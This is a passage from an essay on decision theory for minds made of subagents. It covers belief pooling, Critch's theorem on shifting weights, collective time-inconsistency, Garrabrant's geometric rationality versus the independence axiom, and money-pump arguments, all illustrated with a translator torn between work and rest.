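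The translator's plan to decide by the weather fails this test. Her work part would prefer the plan to splitting only if the probability of rain were above 0.6, and her rest part only if it were below 0.4, so no forecast they shared could lead both to prefer it.

The Pareto reading of self-alignment is ambiguous when the parts have different beliefs, so it does not settle whether she is self-aligned if she refuses the bet. Both parts expect more from the bet than from splitting the evening, so by their own expectations splitting is not Pareto-optimal. But once the weather is known, splitting gives the parts 3 each, while the bet gives one of them 5 and the other nothing, so neither result is better for both. The case for ignoring their expectations is fairly strong here, since forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 cannot both be good.

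### Pooling beliefs as evidence arrives

Averaging probabilities causes problems when the parts learn something new. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, adds a third possibility to the story of the duel. The first gentleman may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or the second may have a better weapon. The first gentleman assigns these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second assigns them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The averages are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40.

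Both men then learn that neither has a better weapon. If the pair applies Bayes' rule to its averaged probabilities, the chance that the first man is stronger rises to 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. If each man updates separately and the pair averages the results, the chance is about 0.72. With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the duel's expected utility for the pair is 0.08 on the first calculation and −0.19 on the second. Whether they should fight depends on whether they average before or after they learn about the weapons.

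Geometric pooling avoids this. The pooled probability of a state s is

P(s) = P₁(s)^β₁ · P₂(s)^β₂ / Z,

where the weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. With equal weights, the pair arrives at about 0.80 whether it pools first or updates first. Dietrich proved that, with at least three states and fixed individual utilities, a continuous rule updates correctly and satisfies a minimal Pareto condition if and only if it adds utilities and pools beliefs geometrically. The minimal condition applies only when the members agree about the probability of everything.

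Dietrich chose such a weak condition because people can share a belief for incompatible reasons. Both the translator's parts might be 80 per cent sure that her publisher will extend the deadline. One thinks the editor has said yes and is honest, while the other thinks the editor has said no but always relents. If both parts therefore want to rest tonight, their agreement hides a disagreement about the editor. Their agreement would still count under Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, because the parts agree on the probability that matters.

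Geometric pooling has its own drawback, since its results depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose the work part gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the rest part gives it 0.1. If the only states are rain and dry weather, the pooled probability of rain is 0.5. If we then divide dry weather into cloudy and sunny, the work part might give each 0.05, while the rest part gives cloudy weather 0.85 and sunny weather 0.05. Neither part has changed its forecast of rain, but the pooled probability of rain rises to 0.54. An ordinary average would stay at 0.5. Dietrich replies that people often revise their own probabilities when they think of finer possibilities, so averaging is not fully stable in practice either.

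### When every component gains from pooling

Geometric pooling is also called logarithmic pooling because it averages the logarithms of probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) uses it to model an agent made of component agents. Each component is a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what the component predicts and what it favours. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because training a language model amounts to maximising the log-probability of its training text. If we take a weighted sum of the components' utilities and turn the result back into a distribution, we get the logarithmic pool.

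A component gains from joining the pool if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution P than under its own distribution Pᵢ:

E_P[log Pᵢ] > E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

Suppose the translator's two parts both favour splitting the evening, and each gives a tiny probability to the other's preferred alternative. The table uses natural logarithms and weights both parts equally.

| | Split | Work | Rest | Each part's expected utility |
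|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work part alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| Rest part alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.54 |
| Ordinary average | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 |

The first two rows show the expected utility of the part named. The logarithmic pool favours outcomes that neither part finds very unlikely, so it gives splitting a higher probability than either part did alone, and both parts gain slightly. With an ordinary average, each part sometimes gets the outcome it considers nearly impossible, and both lose.

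Lee and colleagues proved that every component can gain when there are at least three outcomes, for suitable distributions and weights. This is impossible with only two outcomes, because the pooled probability then lies between the two components' probabilities. If both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose. With ordinary averaging, no component can gain unless another loses, however many outcomes there are. Even with logarithmic pooling, some groups of components have no set of positive weights that would let them all gain.

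The model treats predicting an outcome and wanting it as the same thing, whereas Savage kept them apart. A part that expects rain would count as wanting rain. The model also sets a low standard for a gain, because a part can gain from a pool simply because the pool is more concentrated than the part's own distribution. For example, each of the translator's parts would have an expected utility of −0.22 if she split every evening, much better than the −0.54 it gets from its own distribution. The theorems describe when distributions combine well by this measure, but a mind that satisfies them need not do what its parts want in the ordinary sense.

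### Critch's theorem

Under the rules that pool beliefs, the whole declines some bets that all its parts want. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, instead asks what follows if the whole takes every such bet. He considers two players who build a machine to act for both of them. The players have different utilities and beliefs, and each judges the machine's policy by their own beliefs. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

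A policy is Pareto-optimal here if no other policy is better for both players by their own expectations. The machine can choose between policies at random, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some weights. Now suppose the machine observes o and has to act. Each player's expectation for the whole policy counts what happens after o in proportion to the probability that player gave to o. After observing o, the machine must therefore choose the action that maximises

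w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ given o] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ given o].

Each player's weight is multiplied by the probability that player gave to what the machine observed. We can then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

If the translator's parts start with equal weights and it rains, the weights become proportional to 0.5 · 0.9 and 0.5 · 0.1, which normalize to 0.9 and 0.1. Working all evening is then worth 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 to the whole, and splitting the evening is worth 3, so she works. If it stays dry, she rests. These choices make up the bet from which each part expected 4.5. If the forecasts had been 0.55 and 0.45, the weights after rain would have been only 0.55 and 0.45, and she would still have split the evening.

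No fixed weights can do as well for both parts. With fixed weights, she either splits every evening, which gives each part 3, or favours the same part every evening, which gives the other nothing. Even if w is exactly 0.4 or 0.6 and she breaks ties according to the weather, one part expects no more than 3. Critch shows the same thing with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether its camera will show the cake as red or green. Each expects 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour better, but only 20 if it always cuts the cake in half.

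If the parts have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore a special case. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later treatment of the theorem, also shows this.

Critch suggests that we can also view the changing weights as probabilities assigned to two hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. The machine behaves as if it were uncertain which hypothesis was correct and updated by Bayes' rule. A person whose mind worked like this might feel that she was discovering the answer to a moral question when she was really settling a bet between her parts. Critch acknowledges that this view mixes facts and values in a way many people consider a mistake.

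The theorem depends on the parts being able to commit in advance. After rain, the rest part gets 0 from an evening of work but could get 1 by pressing for the whole evening and making her dither, so it would break the agreement if it could. Critch also assumes that neither part wants to learn from the other's beliefs. But if the work part has seen a forecast that the rest part has not, the rest part should want to see it too, and might give up some weight in exchange. If the parts have to report their beliefs, they may also have reasons to misreport them.

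### Losing influence by predicting badly

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar accept that Critch has found a partial solution but call it "somewhat cruel". If a part predicts badly, its values can stop affecting the whole's decisions, even if those values have nothing to do with prediction.

The rest part can lose its influence quickly. Suppose it rains on six of the next ten days, and each part makes the same forecast every day. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the work part's weight to the rest part's by 9, and each dry day divides it by 9. After ten days the ratio is 9⁶/9⁴ = 81, so the work part has almost 99 per cent of the weight and she works whatever the next day's weather. The work part's forecast was also poor, because it gave rain a probability of 0.9 and it rained only 60 per cent of the time. It gained control because the rest part's forecast was worse,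 and her need for rest hasn't changed.

Kulveit and Hadshar add that parts have to divide limited computing power between working out what they value and modelling the world. Parts whose values are easy to compute have more computing power left for prediction, so they would tend to gain weight. The part of the translator that wants rest may be one of these.

Each part wanted these terms at the start because it expected to win, and at least one was mistaken. This weakens any defense of the theorem that appeals to their initial agreement. Gilboa and his colleagues made the same objection to spurious unanimity. The translator can protect her parts' values from their bad forecasts by pooling beliefs and keeping the utility weights fixed, as Dietrich's rule does. She will then sometimes refuse a bet that all her parts want, but this seems a minor drawback for a mind that wants to keep all its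 values.

### Subagents with different patience

Subagents that agree about every fact can still disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose one subagent multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each period of delay, and another multiplies it by 0.5. Each discounts exponentially, so its preferences never change just because time passes. The mind as a whole averages their valuations.

| | Patient part | Impatient part | Average |
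|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13.5 next period | 12.15 | 6.75 | 9.45 |
| 10 next period | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 13.5 in two periods | 10.94 | 3.38 | 7.16 |

The whole chooses 10 now over 13.5 next period, but when both rewards are delayed by one more period, it prefers the 13.5. If it uses the same weights when the next period arrives, it abandons its plan to wait and takes the 10. This looks like the reversal that Ainslie explained with hyperbolic discounting, although neither part discounts hyperbolically. A large enough population of exponential discounters can produce his curve exactly. If their discount rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average value of a reward after a delay t is 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value.

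Someone can profit from the reversal. Suppose the whole is due to receive 10 next period. Today it will pay 0.1 to exchange this for 13.5 a period later, because it values the 10 at 7 and the 13.5 at 7.16. When the next period arrives, it will pay 0.5 to exchange the 13.5 for an immediate 10. It then has the 10 it was due, at the original time, but has paid two fees. Both parts would rather have kept the original reward.

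Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this problem is general. They consider individuals who all receive the same stream of consumption and discount it over time. If the individuals differ at all in their time preferences, every Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial method of combining their utility functions must be time-inconsistent. In an earlier abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, they state that this holds even if everyone gets the same utility from consumption at each moment. They conclude that a decision-maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent. Non-dictatorial voting over such streams does not help, because it produces intransitive choices.

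The inconsistency arises because averaging the two discounters produces a discount factor that changes with delay. A weighted sum of their utilities multiplies the value of a reward after t periods by a₁ · 0.9ᵗ + a₂ · 0.5ᵗ. With equal weights, the first period of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.7, the second by about 0.76 and the third by about 0.81. The factor approaches 0.9 because the impatient part places almost no value on distant rewards, so the patient part decides between them. The factor is constant only if one part has all the weight.

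Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which participants acted as "social planners", making choices for groups whose members shared one stream of consumption. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. About a third chose as if simply adding up the members' utilities, while the rest also seemed to care, to varying degrees, about how benefits were distributed. These results suggest that people often choose inconsistently over time when they try to serve individuals with different patience. They are weaker evidence about impatience within one person, because the planners were deciding for other people.

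Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the theorem treats several requirements as one. Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best later. Time invariance means that the whole judges its future the same way on every date. Stationarity means that adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which looks better today. A non-dictatorial whole cannot be stationary, but Millner and Heal show that it can be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance.

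To do this, the whole has to set its weights on the first day and then let them change as time passes. After one period, the parts' weights are proportional to 0.5 · 0.9 and 0.5 · 0.5, or about 0.64 and 0.36. The 13.5 due next period is then worth about 10.2 to the whole, so the whole waits as planned. The weights change as they do in Critch's theorem, except that each part's weight is multiplied by its discount factor instead of by the probability it gave to an observation.

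After ten periods, the impatient part has less than 0.3 per cent of the weight. On the first day it had little reason to object, because it cared little about what would happen ten periods later. But when the tenth period arrives, it wants an immediate reward as much as it ever did. The whole can either restore equal weights every day and keep changing its plans, or keep its plans and let the impatient part's weight shrink towards zero. Millner and Heal argue that if the individuals discount exponentially, their choices give no guidance on which the whole should do.

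## Fairness between subagents and the independence axiom

Suppose the translator must spend her whole evening either working or resting. Working gives one part of her a utility of 5 and the other 0, resting does the reverse, and tossing a coin to decide gives each part an expected utility of 2.5. If she ranks the options by adding up her parts' utilities with equal weights, she is indifferent between all three, although only the coin toss gives both parts a chance of getting 5.

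Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case of this kind against Harsanyi's theorem. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates it as a choice between one policy for certain and a lottery that gives each of two policies a probability of 1/2. When one of two people must lose, the lottery seems fairer than picking the loser.

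The independence axiom forbids the translator from preferring the coin toss to both working and resting. If she likes working at least as much as resting, the axiom requires that preference to hold after an even chance of working is mixed into both options. Working remains certain and resting becomes the coin toss, so she must like working at least as much as the toss. If she prefers resting, mixing in an even chance of resting shows that she must like resting at least as much as the toss.

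Harsanyi defended the axiom in 1975. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes his view that people who act for others must follow "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Amartya Sen replied that he did not believe a higher standard required following the independence axiom. A higher standard might mean more caution about risk, but under Harsanyi's premises the whole cannot be more cautious than its members.

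Peitler sides with Harsanyi and thinks the coin appeals to us for reasons that have little to do with randomness. People may mind losing less if they had a chance of winning. A coin is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. He suggests asking whether the toss would still seem better if the arbitrator did it in secret, so that nobody could take comfort in the procedure. He notes that the American Arbitration Association, whose rules call for fair decisions, reports deciding clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases.

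Suppose a better desk lamp makes working worth 5.1 to the work part. With equal weights, working now has the highest total, so the translator would work every evening if she tossed only to break ties, but would keep tossing if she valued the toss itself. Peitler's point about bias is less reassuring inside a mind, because he assumes an unbiased arbitrator and the translator may have no arbitrator apart from whichever part is stronger at the moment.

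### Geometric rationality

In 2022 the researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a rule that does prefer the toss, and accepted that it violates independence. He calls it geometric rationality. For a mind with two parts, the score of a lottery L is

G(L) = E₁(L)^w₁ · E₂(L)^w₂,

where E₁(L) and E₂(L) are the parts' expected utilities, neither of them negative, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The mind prefers the lottery with the higher score. If one part has all the weight, the score is simply that part's expected utility, so VNM-rational agents are a special case.

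With equal weights, the score is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities.

| | Work part | Rest part | Equal-weight average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss between working and resting | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dithering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Working | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Resting | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Splitting the evening (mutual cooperation) still ranks first. Working and resting, in which only one part defects, now rank last because each leaves one part with nothing.

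Independence fails when we add a chance of resting. The translator prefers dithering to working, by 1 to 0. Now mix an even chance of resting into each:

- Working or resting gives the parts 2.5 each, for a score of 2.5.
- Dithering or resting gives the work part 0.5 and the rest part 3, for a score of √1.5, or about 1.22.

Her preference has reversed, although she mixed the same lottery into both options with the same probability. Working was unacceptable only because the rest part got nothing, so any chance greater than 1/21 of resting is enough to reverse her preference.

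The rule averages utilities over the chances first and then multiplies the averages. If the translator instead multiplied the utilities for each possible evening and then averaged the products, she would satisfy all four axioms, but the toss would score 0 and she would prefer to dither. Caring about equality in the final result makes her violate the Pareto condition, as it did when she disliked lopsided evenings, whereas caring about equality of chances makes her violate independence.

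### A couple and a job offer

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were their only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which would be far better than Boston for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They will move there if he gets the offer. Otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta, because the chance of California already gives Bob such good prospects.

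Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his story:

| | Alice | Bob | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 2.45 |
| Boston | 4 | 3 | 3.46 |
| California | 4 | 10 | 6.32 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.2 | 6.01 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.6 | 5.87 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but a high enough chance of an offer in California reverses this. With these numbers, they plan on Atlanta when the chance is above 1/3 and on Boston when it is lower.

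As with Nash's bargaining solution, the implied weights depend on the options, and gains count for less when they go to a person who already expects more. Without California as an option, Bob expects less than Alice, so his gains count for more. Adding California makes him expect almost twice as much as she does, so his gains then count for less. Garrabrant thinks it also makes sense for one person to weigh her different kinds of preference this way.

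### Where to put zero

Multiplying one part's utilities by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, unlike in a plain sum. Adding a constant, however, can change it. If we add 1 to all the payoffs, the preferences of the two parts do not change, but the scores do:

| | Payoffs after adding 1 | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 4, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3.5, 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
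| Working | 6, 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Dithering | 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |

Working now scores higher than dithering, as it does whenever the added constant is above 1/3. If we add 100, the toss scores 102.5 and working scores 102.47, so the rule hardly distinguishes between them and is almost an equal-weight sum. The choice of zero point therefore determines how much fairness matters.

Unlike money, a part's satisfaction with an evening has no natural zero. We could set each part's worst option to 0, as the current payoffs do, but then an option that no part wants can change the result, as it can when we equalise ranges. Suppose again that the translator could work through the night, which is worth 0 to the work part and −10 to the rest part. To make this the rest part's zero, we add 10 to all its payoffs. Splitting the evening is then worth 3 and 13, for a score of 6.24, and working is worth 5 and 10,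 for a score of 7.07, so she now works all evening instead of splitting it.

Nash's bargaining solution measures each part's gains from what it would get without an agreement. This gives zero a clearer meaning, and it also lets a part's power to hold out affect the outcome. Some options then give a part less than zero. The rule must exclude these options before it compares scores. Otherwise, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, it could select an option that is worse for everyone than no agreement.

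### Writing fairness into the outcomes

John Broome would defend independence as he defends transitivity, by describing the outcomes in more detail. On this view, resting after losing a fair toss and resting because someone decided on it are different outcomes, even if the hours on the sofa are the same. The mind as a whole can then prefer the toss because it leads to better outcomes, without violating any axiom.

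This works most simply when the parts care about how the decision was made. Suppose losing a fair toss is worth 0.5 to a part, while being overruled is worth 0. Each part then expects 2.75 from the toss, and the toss has a higher equal-weight sum than working or resting outright. A translator with such parts is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler's secret coin tests whether her parts do care about how the decision was made, since a part that does not know about the toss cannot value having had a chance.

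One commenter on Garrabrant's essay applied the same idea to the couple. The couple's utility function could depend on whether the job offer arrives, favouring Bob's wishes if it does and Alice's if it doesn't. The commenter found this more natural, because the couple would care about events and not about probabilities. But it does not reproduce Garrabrant's rule. If no offer arrives, this utility function favours Atlanta even when the chance of an offer was only one in ten, whereas under Garrabrant's rule the couple would then choose Boston.

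A utility function can reproduce the rule only if each outcome also records how likely the alternatives were. For example, "Atlanta, with no job offer" becomes "Atlanta, after an 80 per cent chance of California came to nothing". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then requires preferences over some lotteries that cannot exist, such as one that yields this outcome for certain.

The bigger problem is that whenever outcomes can be described in unlimited detail, the axiom may no longer rule anything out. *On The Independence Axiom*, a recent essay that argues for dropping the axiom, therefore criticizes only the version in which outcomes are things like money or years of life. That version does restrict preferences, and people often violate it.

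The essay's main example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer one million euros for certain to an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The only difference between the two choices is that the second replaces an 89 per cent chance of one million with an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both options, so independence forbids this combination of preferences. Elliott Thornley commented that people may expect to feel extra disappointment if they give up a certain million and get nothing. Getting nothing would then be a different outcome in each choice.

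Another commenter suggested testing this explanation by giving the money to a charity and never telling the person who chooses how much it received. If the usual pattern persists, disappointment at the result cannot explain it. One reader thought he would still choose in the usual way for a charity with little money, but would take the gamble both times if a friend stood to gain about ten dollars. These are only one person's answers, and his choice for the charity may reflect how much it needs its first million. But the proposed test, like the secret coin, shows how to check a redescription. Anyone who adds a detail to an outcome should be able to say what would happen if that detail were removed.

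### Whether the rule expresses a preference

Some critics accept that a group may have good reasons to toss coins but deny that doing so shows a group preference. A second commenter on Garrabrant's essay argued that a decision rule can be inefficient for practical reasons, such as making honesty worthwhile, but that it is then a mechanism for governing the group. He claimed that, by Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum of the members' utilities deserves to count as what the group prefers. He wanted Garrabrant to call the rule by an existing name, such as the proportional-fair rule, and not to present it as a rival account of rationality.

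Garrabrant asked in return whether Bob could have preferences when the couple could not, and if so, why. His question is harder to answer for a mind made of parts than for a marriage. If a group that decides by a fair procedure has no preferences, then neither does a translator whose parts decide that way, even though we would ordinarily say she prefers to give both parts a chance. The appeal to Harsanyi's theorem is also circular, because the theorem assumes independence for the whole.

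The same critic argued, more convincingly, that Bob could promise to compensate Alice if the offer failed and they moved to Boston, and that both might prefer this to moving to Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and then compensate whoever lost. He had chosen a large decision for his example because compensation would be difficult. The translator's decisions about her evenings are smaller, and a part that loses tonight can get more time tomorrow, so she may need the coin less.

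### After the coin lands

The most serious objection to the rule is that it can lead someone to keep tossing a coin instead of acting on the result. Suppose the translator can work, rest, dither or toss a coin, but cannot split the evening. She tosses, and the result is that she should work. If she now scores only what is still possible, working is worth 0 and another toss is worth 2.5. She will toss again, and will do the same after the next result, so someone could charge her for every toss.

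The economist Peter Hammond generalised this kind of argument in 1988. He assumed that an agent carries out the plans it makes (dynamic consistency) and that its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen (consequentialism). *On The Independence Axiom* stresses that these assumptions together imply independence, but that an agent can avoid exploitation by keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism. Hammond has since developed the idea further, and Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, quotes him as regarding a 2022 article as an advance on the 1988 paper.

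The translator could try to protect herself by predicting her later choices. Suppose she has time for only one toss. Whether it selects work or rest, following it will score 0 and dithering 1, so she will dither. She can foresee this, so she dithers from the start and each part gets 1. If she could rely on herself to follow the result, each part would expect 2.5. Thornley pointed out that avoidable losses of this kind count as money pumps on the usual definition, and the essay's author accepted the correction.

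The remaining option is commitment. A resolute translator, in Edward McClennen's sense, follows the coin toss because it is part of a plan that was fair to both parts. Garrabrant gives the same answer for his couple. If the offer does not come and somebody invites them to pay a penny to move to Boston instead of Atlanta, they refuse, because Bob had an 80 per cent chance of California and can accept a worse result if he didn't get it. Garrabrant calls such agents updateless, because after learning that the offer did not come, they still choose by the policy they would have wanted before they knew. In a 2022 comment, he argued that every argument he knew for having a utility function assumes that people stop caring about possibilities once they learn that these didn't happen.

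If the couple keep to their plan, their later behaviour looks consistent. A weighted sum that gives Alice a weight of 0.65 ranks California first, Atlanta second and Boston third, which fits everything they do. We can see the violation only by comparing their behaviour with what they would have done if California had never been possible.

Thornley raised Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice against the essay. Either the agent acts against her preferences when the time comes, which seems irrational, or she has changed her preferences and is no longer defending the original ones. The essay's author replied that a preference about a whole course of events need not change along the way. The couple could say this too, since they still want Atlanta after the bad news. But they then care about what might have happened as well as what will, which brings Garrabrant's defence close to Broome's.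 Both make the past chance of California relevant to the value of Atlanta, but they differ over whether to count that chance as part of the outcome.

Garrabrant goes further by applying the policy to agreements that nobody made. If the couple had never thought about Atlanta and Boston until the offer fell through, he thinks they might still do what they would have agreed in advance. This is harder to defend. With the utilities in the table, the agreement would have favoured Atlanta only if the chance of an offer had been above 1/3, so Alice would have a reason to remember the offer as likely and Bob to remember it as unlikely.

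The part that loses the toss may not want to keep the commitment, even if the whole does. When the coin tells the translator to work, the rest part gets 0 if it gives way and 1 if it presses for the whole evening. Repeated play can deter it from pressing. Suppose both parts would respond to a broken agreement by pressing forever. The loser then gets 0 tonight and 2.5 on each later evening if it gives way, or 1 every evening if it presses. With a discount factor of d, giving way is at least as good when 2.5d/(1 − d) ≥ 1/(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.4. Moderately patient parts can therefore decide their evenings by coin. A couple who will move house only once have no later tosses to protect, so they need another reason to keep their word.

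*On The Independence Axiom* also relies on arguments that have little to do with fairness, such as that several research programmes have independently weakened the axiom. Thornley answered that two of the theories it lists, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, are meant to describe how people choose, not how they should choose, although the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of rank-dependent utility as a standard of rationality.

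The essay also appeals to ergodicity economics, which recommends maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth. When gains compound, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. A commenter objected that someone with a logarithmic utility function does this and still satisfies independence. The author replied that the recommended rule changes when gains add up instead of compounding, so an agent's choice between two gambles can depend on how gains accumulate. Even if this reply succeeds, an agent with a single goal could have the same reason to drop the axiom, so the argument has no bearing on how subagents should treat each other.

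Another way to be fair is to bargain once, over everything. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* takes this approach for an AI that considers people equally likely to value puppies or rainbows, and has to learn which. If people value rainbows, making rainbows is worth 100 in each of the two possible worlds, including the one that turns out not to be real. If they value puppies, making puppies is worth 90 in each. An AI that fixes its policy in advance by expected utility will always make rainbows, even after learning that people want puppies, because that policy has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for making whatever people turn out to want.

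Demski instead treats the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The starting point for each is what it would get if the AI just acted on what it learned, and the AI chooses the complete policy with the largest product of gains over that starting point. The puppy hypothesis can no longer end up with nothing. The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal and so maximises some weighted sum, which is why Demski can describe his proposal as VNM-rational and Garrabrant's as not. But the method fails if two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. Whatever one gains the other loses, so no acceptable policy has a product above zero, and a policy that benefits every other hypothesis scores the same as one that benefits none.

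### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, who helped develop the model of agents as pooled probability distributions, proposed another response in 2025. He imagines that Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and want to merge into one agent. If that agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it either gives all the cake to one of them or does not care who gets it. If it does not care, the smallest incentive could turn it against either of them. They could toss a coin to choose whose agent to build, but the loser would have a strong reason to back out. They cannot make the new agent value fairness between them, because the weighted sum includes only their own utilities.

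A commenter replied that people who valued cake in this way would not mind if the merged agent gave every cake to whoever was easier to supply. Each might get nothing half the time and slightly more than twice as much the other half, so both would gain on average. Ngo agreed, but thinks this solution fails when bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob cannot foresee every choice their agent will face, and each can lie about what they want. Bob might claim that going without cake makes him very angry. If the agent could check his current utilities, he might even gain by changing himself to make the claim true.

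Ngo therefore wants subagents to bargain over how to make decisions, not over each result. They should look for an incentive-compatible procedure, one that each subagent does best by following honestly. To share a cake, for example, one person can cut and the other choose. Neither has to report a utility, and the method still works when the next cake is a different size.

Ngo calls a mind organised in this way a coalitional agent, and bases it on two theories. He takes from expected utility theory the idea of subagents that have beliefs and goals and can bargain with each other. He takes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience, the idea of a mind whose higher layers predict what its lower layers will register. Some predictions are so firm that the mind acts to make them true instead of revising them, and these serve as its goals. He thinks expected utility theory explains too little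 about how beliefs and goals develop, and active inference too little about how goals compete.

His sketch uses a different procedure for each kind of disagreement:

- *Predictions.* Subagents bet against each other in a market, and its prices serve as the beliefs of the whole.
- *Actions.* They bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. A complicated plan needs one subagent in control of all its steps, which a market in predictions does not provide.
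- *Values.* They vote, because no later event can show which values were correct and so settle a bet. Ngo favours a random ballot, which is random dictatorship with each subagent's chance set by its share of the votes.

Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this. As support, he cites Critch's theorem, in which parts bet their influence on their predictions. He calls the work vague and tentative, and he has no proof that the bargaining would lead there. Here too, a part's values could lose influence because the part predicts badly, unless it keeps its votes when it loses money in the market.

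In the prisoner's dilemma, the random ballot also fails to select the compromise of splitting the evening. Garrabrant's rule selects it, but only if the parts are honest. If the rest part claims that splitting is worth 2.1 to it instead of 3, the highest-scoring plan has her rest all evening about one time in seven and split the other evenings. This raises the rest part's true average from 3 to about 3.3. If the parts can read each other's utilities, they could use Garrabrant's rule and keep the compromise. Otherwise, they may have to accept the ballot's lower average to get honest votes.

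## What expected utility theory still requires of a divided mind

A translator who prefers tossing a coin to choosing between work and rest violates the independence axiom, and one whose parts each have a veto violates completeness. Whether either has gone wrong depends on why anyone should follow the axioms. One answer is that violating them leaves an agent worse off by its own preferences. A second is that satisfying them is part of what it means to have preferences at all. A third is that people, on reflection, accept them as principles for their own choices.

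These answers can conflict. A person may accept transitivity as a principle even if nobody will ever exploit her, or see nothing wrong with her preferences even though she could lose money.

### What money-pump arguments assume

The usual argument for the first answer is the money pump. The translator lost $3 to one because her parts ignored the trades still to come. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that exploitation is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. He therefore relies on a version that also works against agents with foresight.

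We can try it on the translator's three parts, whose majority prefers work to rest, rest to friends, and friends to work. She plans to work tonight. An acquaintance offers to leave her alone for $1. If she refuses, he will offer her an evening of rest instead, free of charge, and stop there if she accepts. If she refuses that too, he will offer her an evening with friends, also free. Her parts reason backwards:

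- At the last offer, the majority would choose friends over work.
- At the second offer, refusing rest would therefore lead to friends, so the majority would choose rest.
- At the first offer, refusing to pay would therefore lead to rest. The work part and the social part would rather work and be $1 poorer, so she pays.

She could have worked without paying anything by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson criticises her cyclic preferences rather than her decision to pay. Given what those preferences would have led her to do later, she had no better choice.

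The money-pump argument assumes decision-tree separability, Gustafsson's term for the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach from that point. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent who recognises the trick can refuse a trade that looks attractive by itself, because refusing leads to an outcome she will prefer. *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that separability fails for updateless agents, who keep to the policy they would have chosen at the start, as Garrabrant's couple does.

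Gustafsson replies by asking how such an agent keeps to her plan. If she binds herself, she uses an option that the original problem did not contain, and we could stipulate that this option is not worth taking. If she simply cares about keeping to the plan, he thinks she is irrational, because by the last offer her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and having adopted it is not itself a reason to follow it.

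This reply is stronger against a single agent than against a divided mind. The translator's plan may be an agreement between parts, and the part that wants rest may have given something up because the part that wants to work promised to stop at nine. That promise is also in the past, but most people think a promise gives a reason to keep it.

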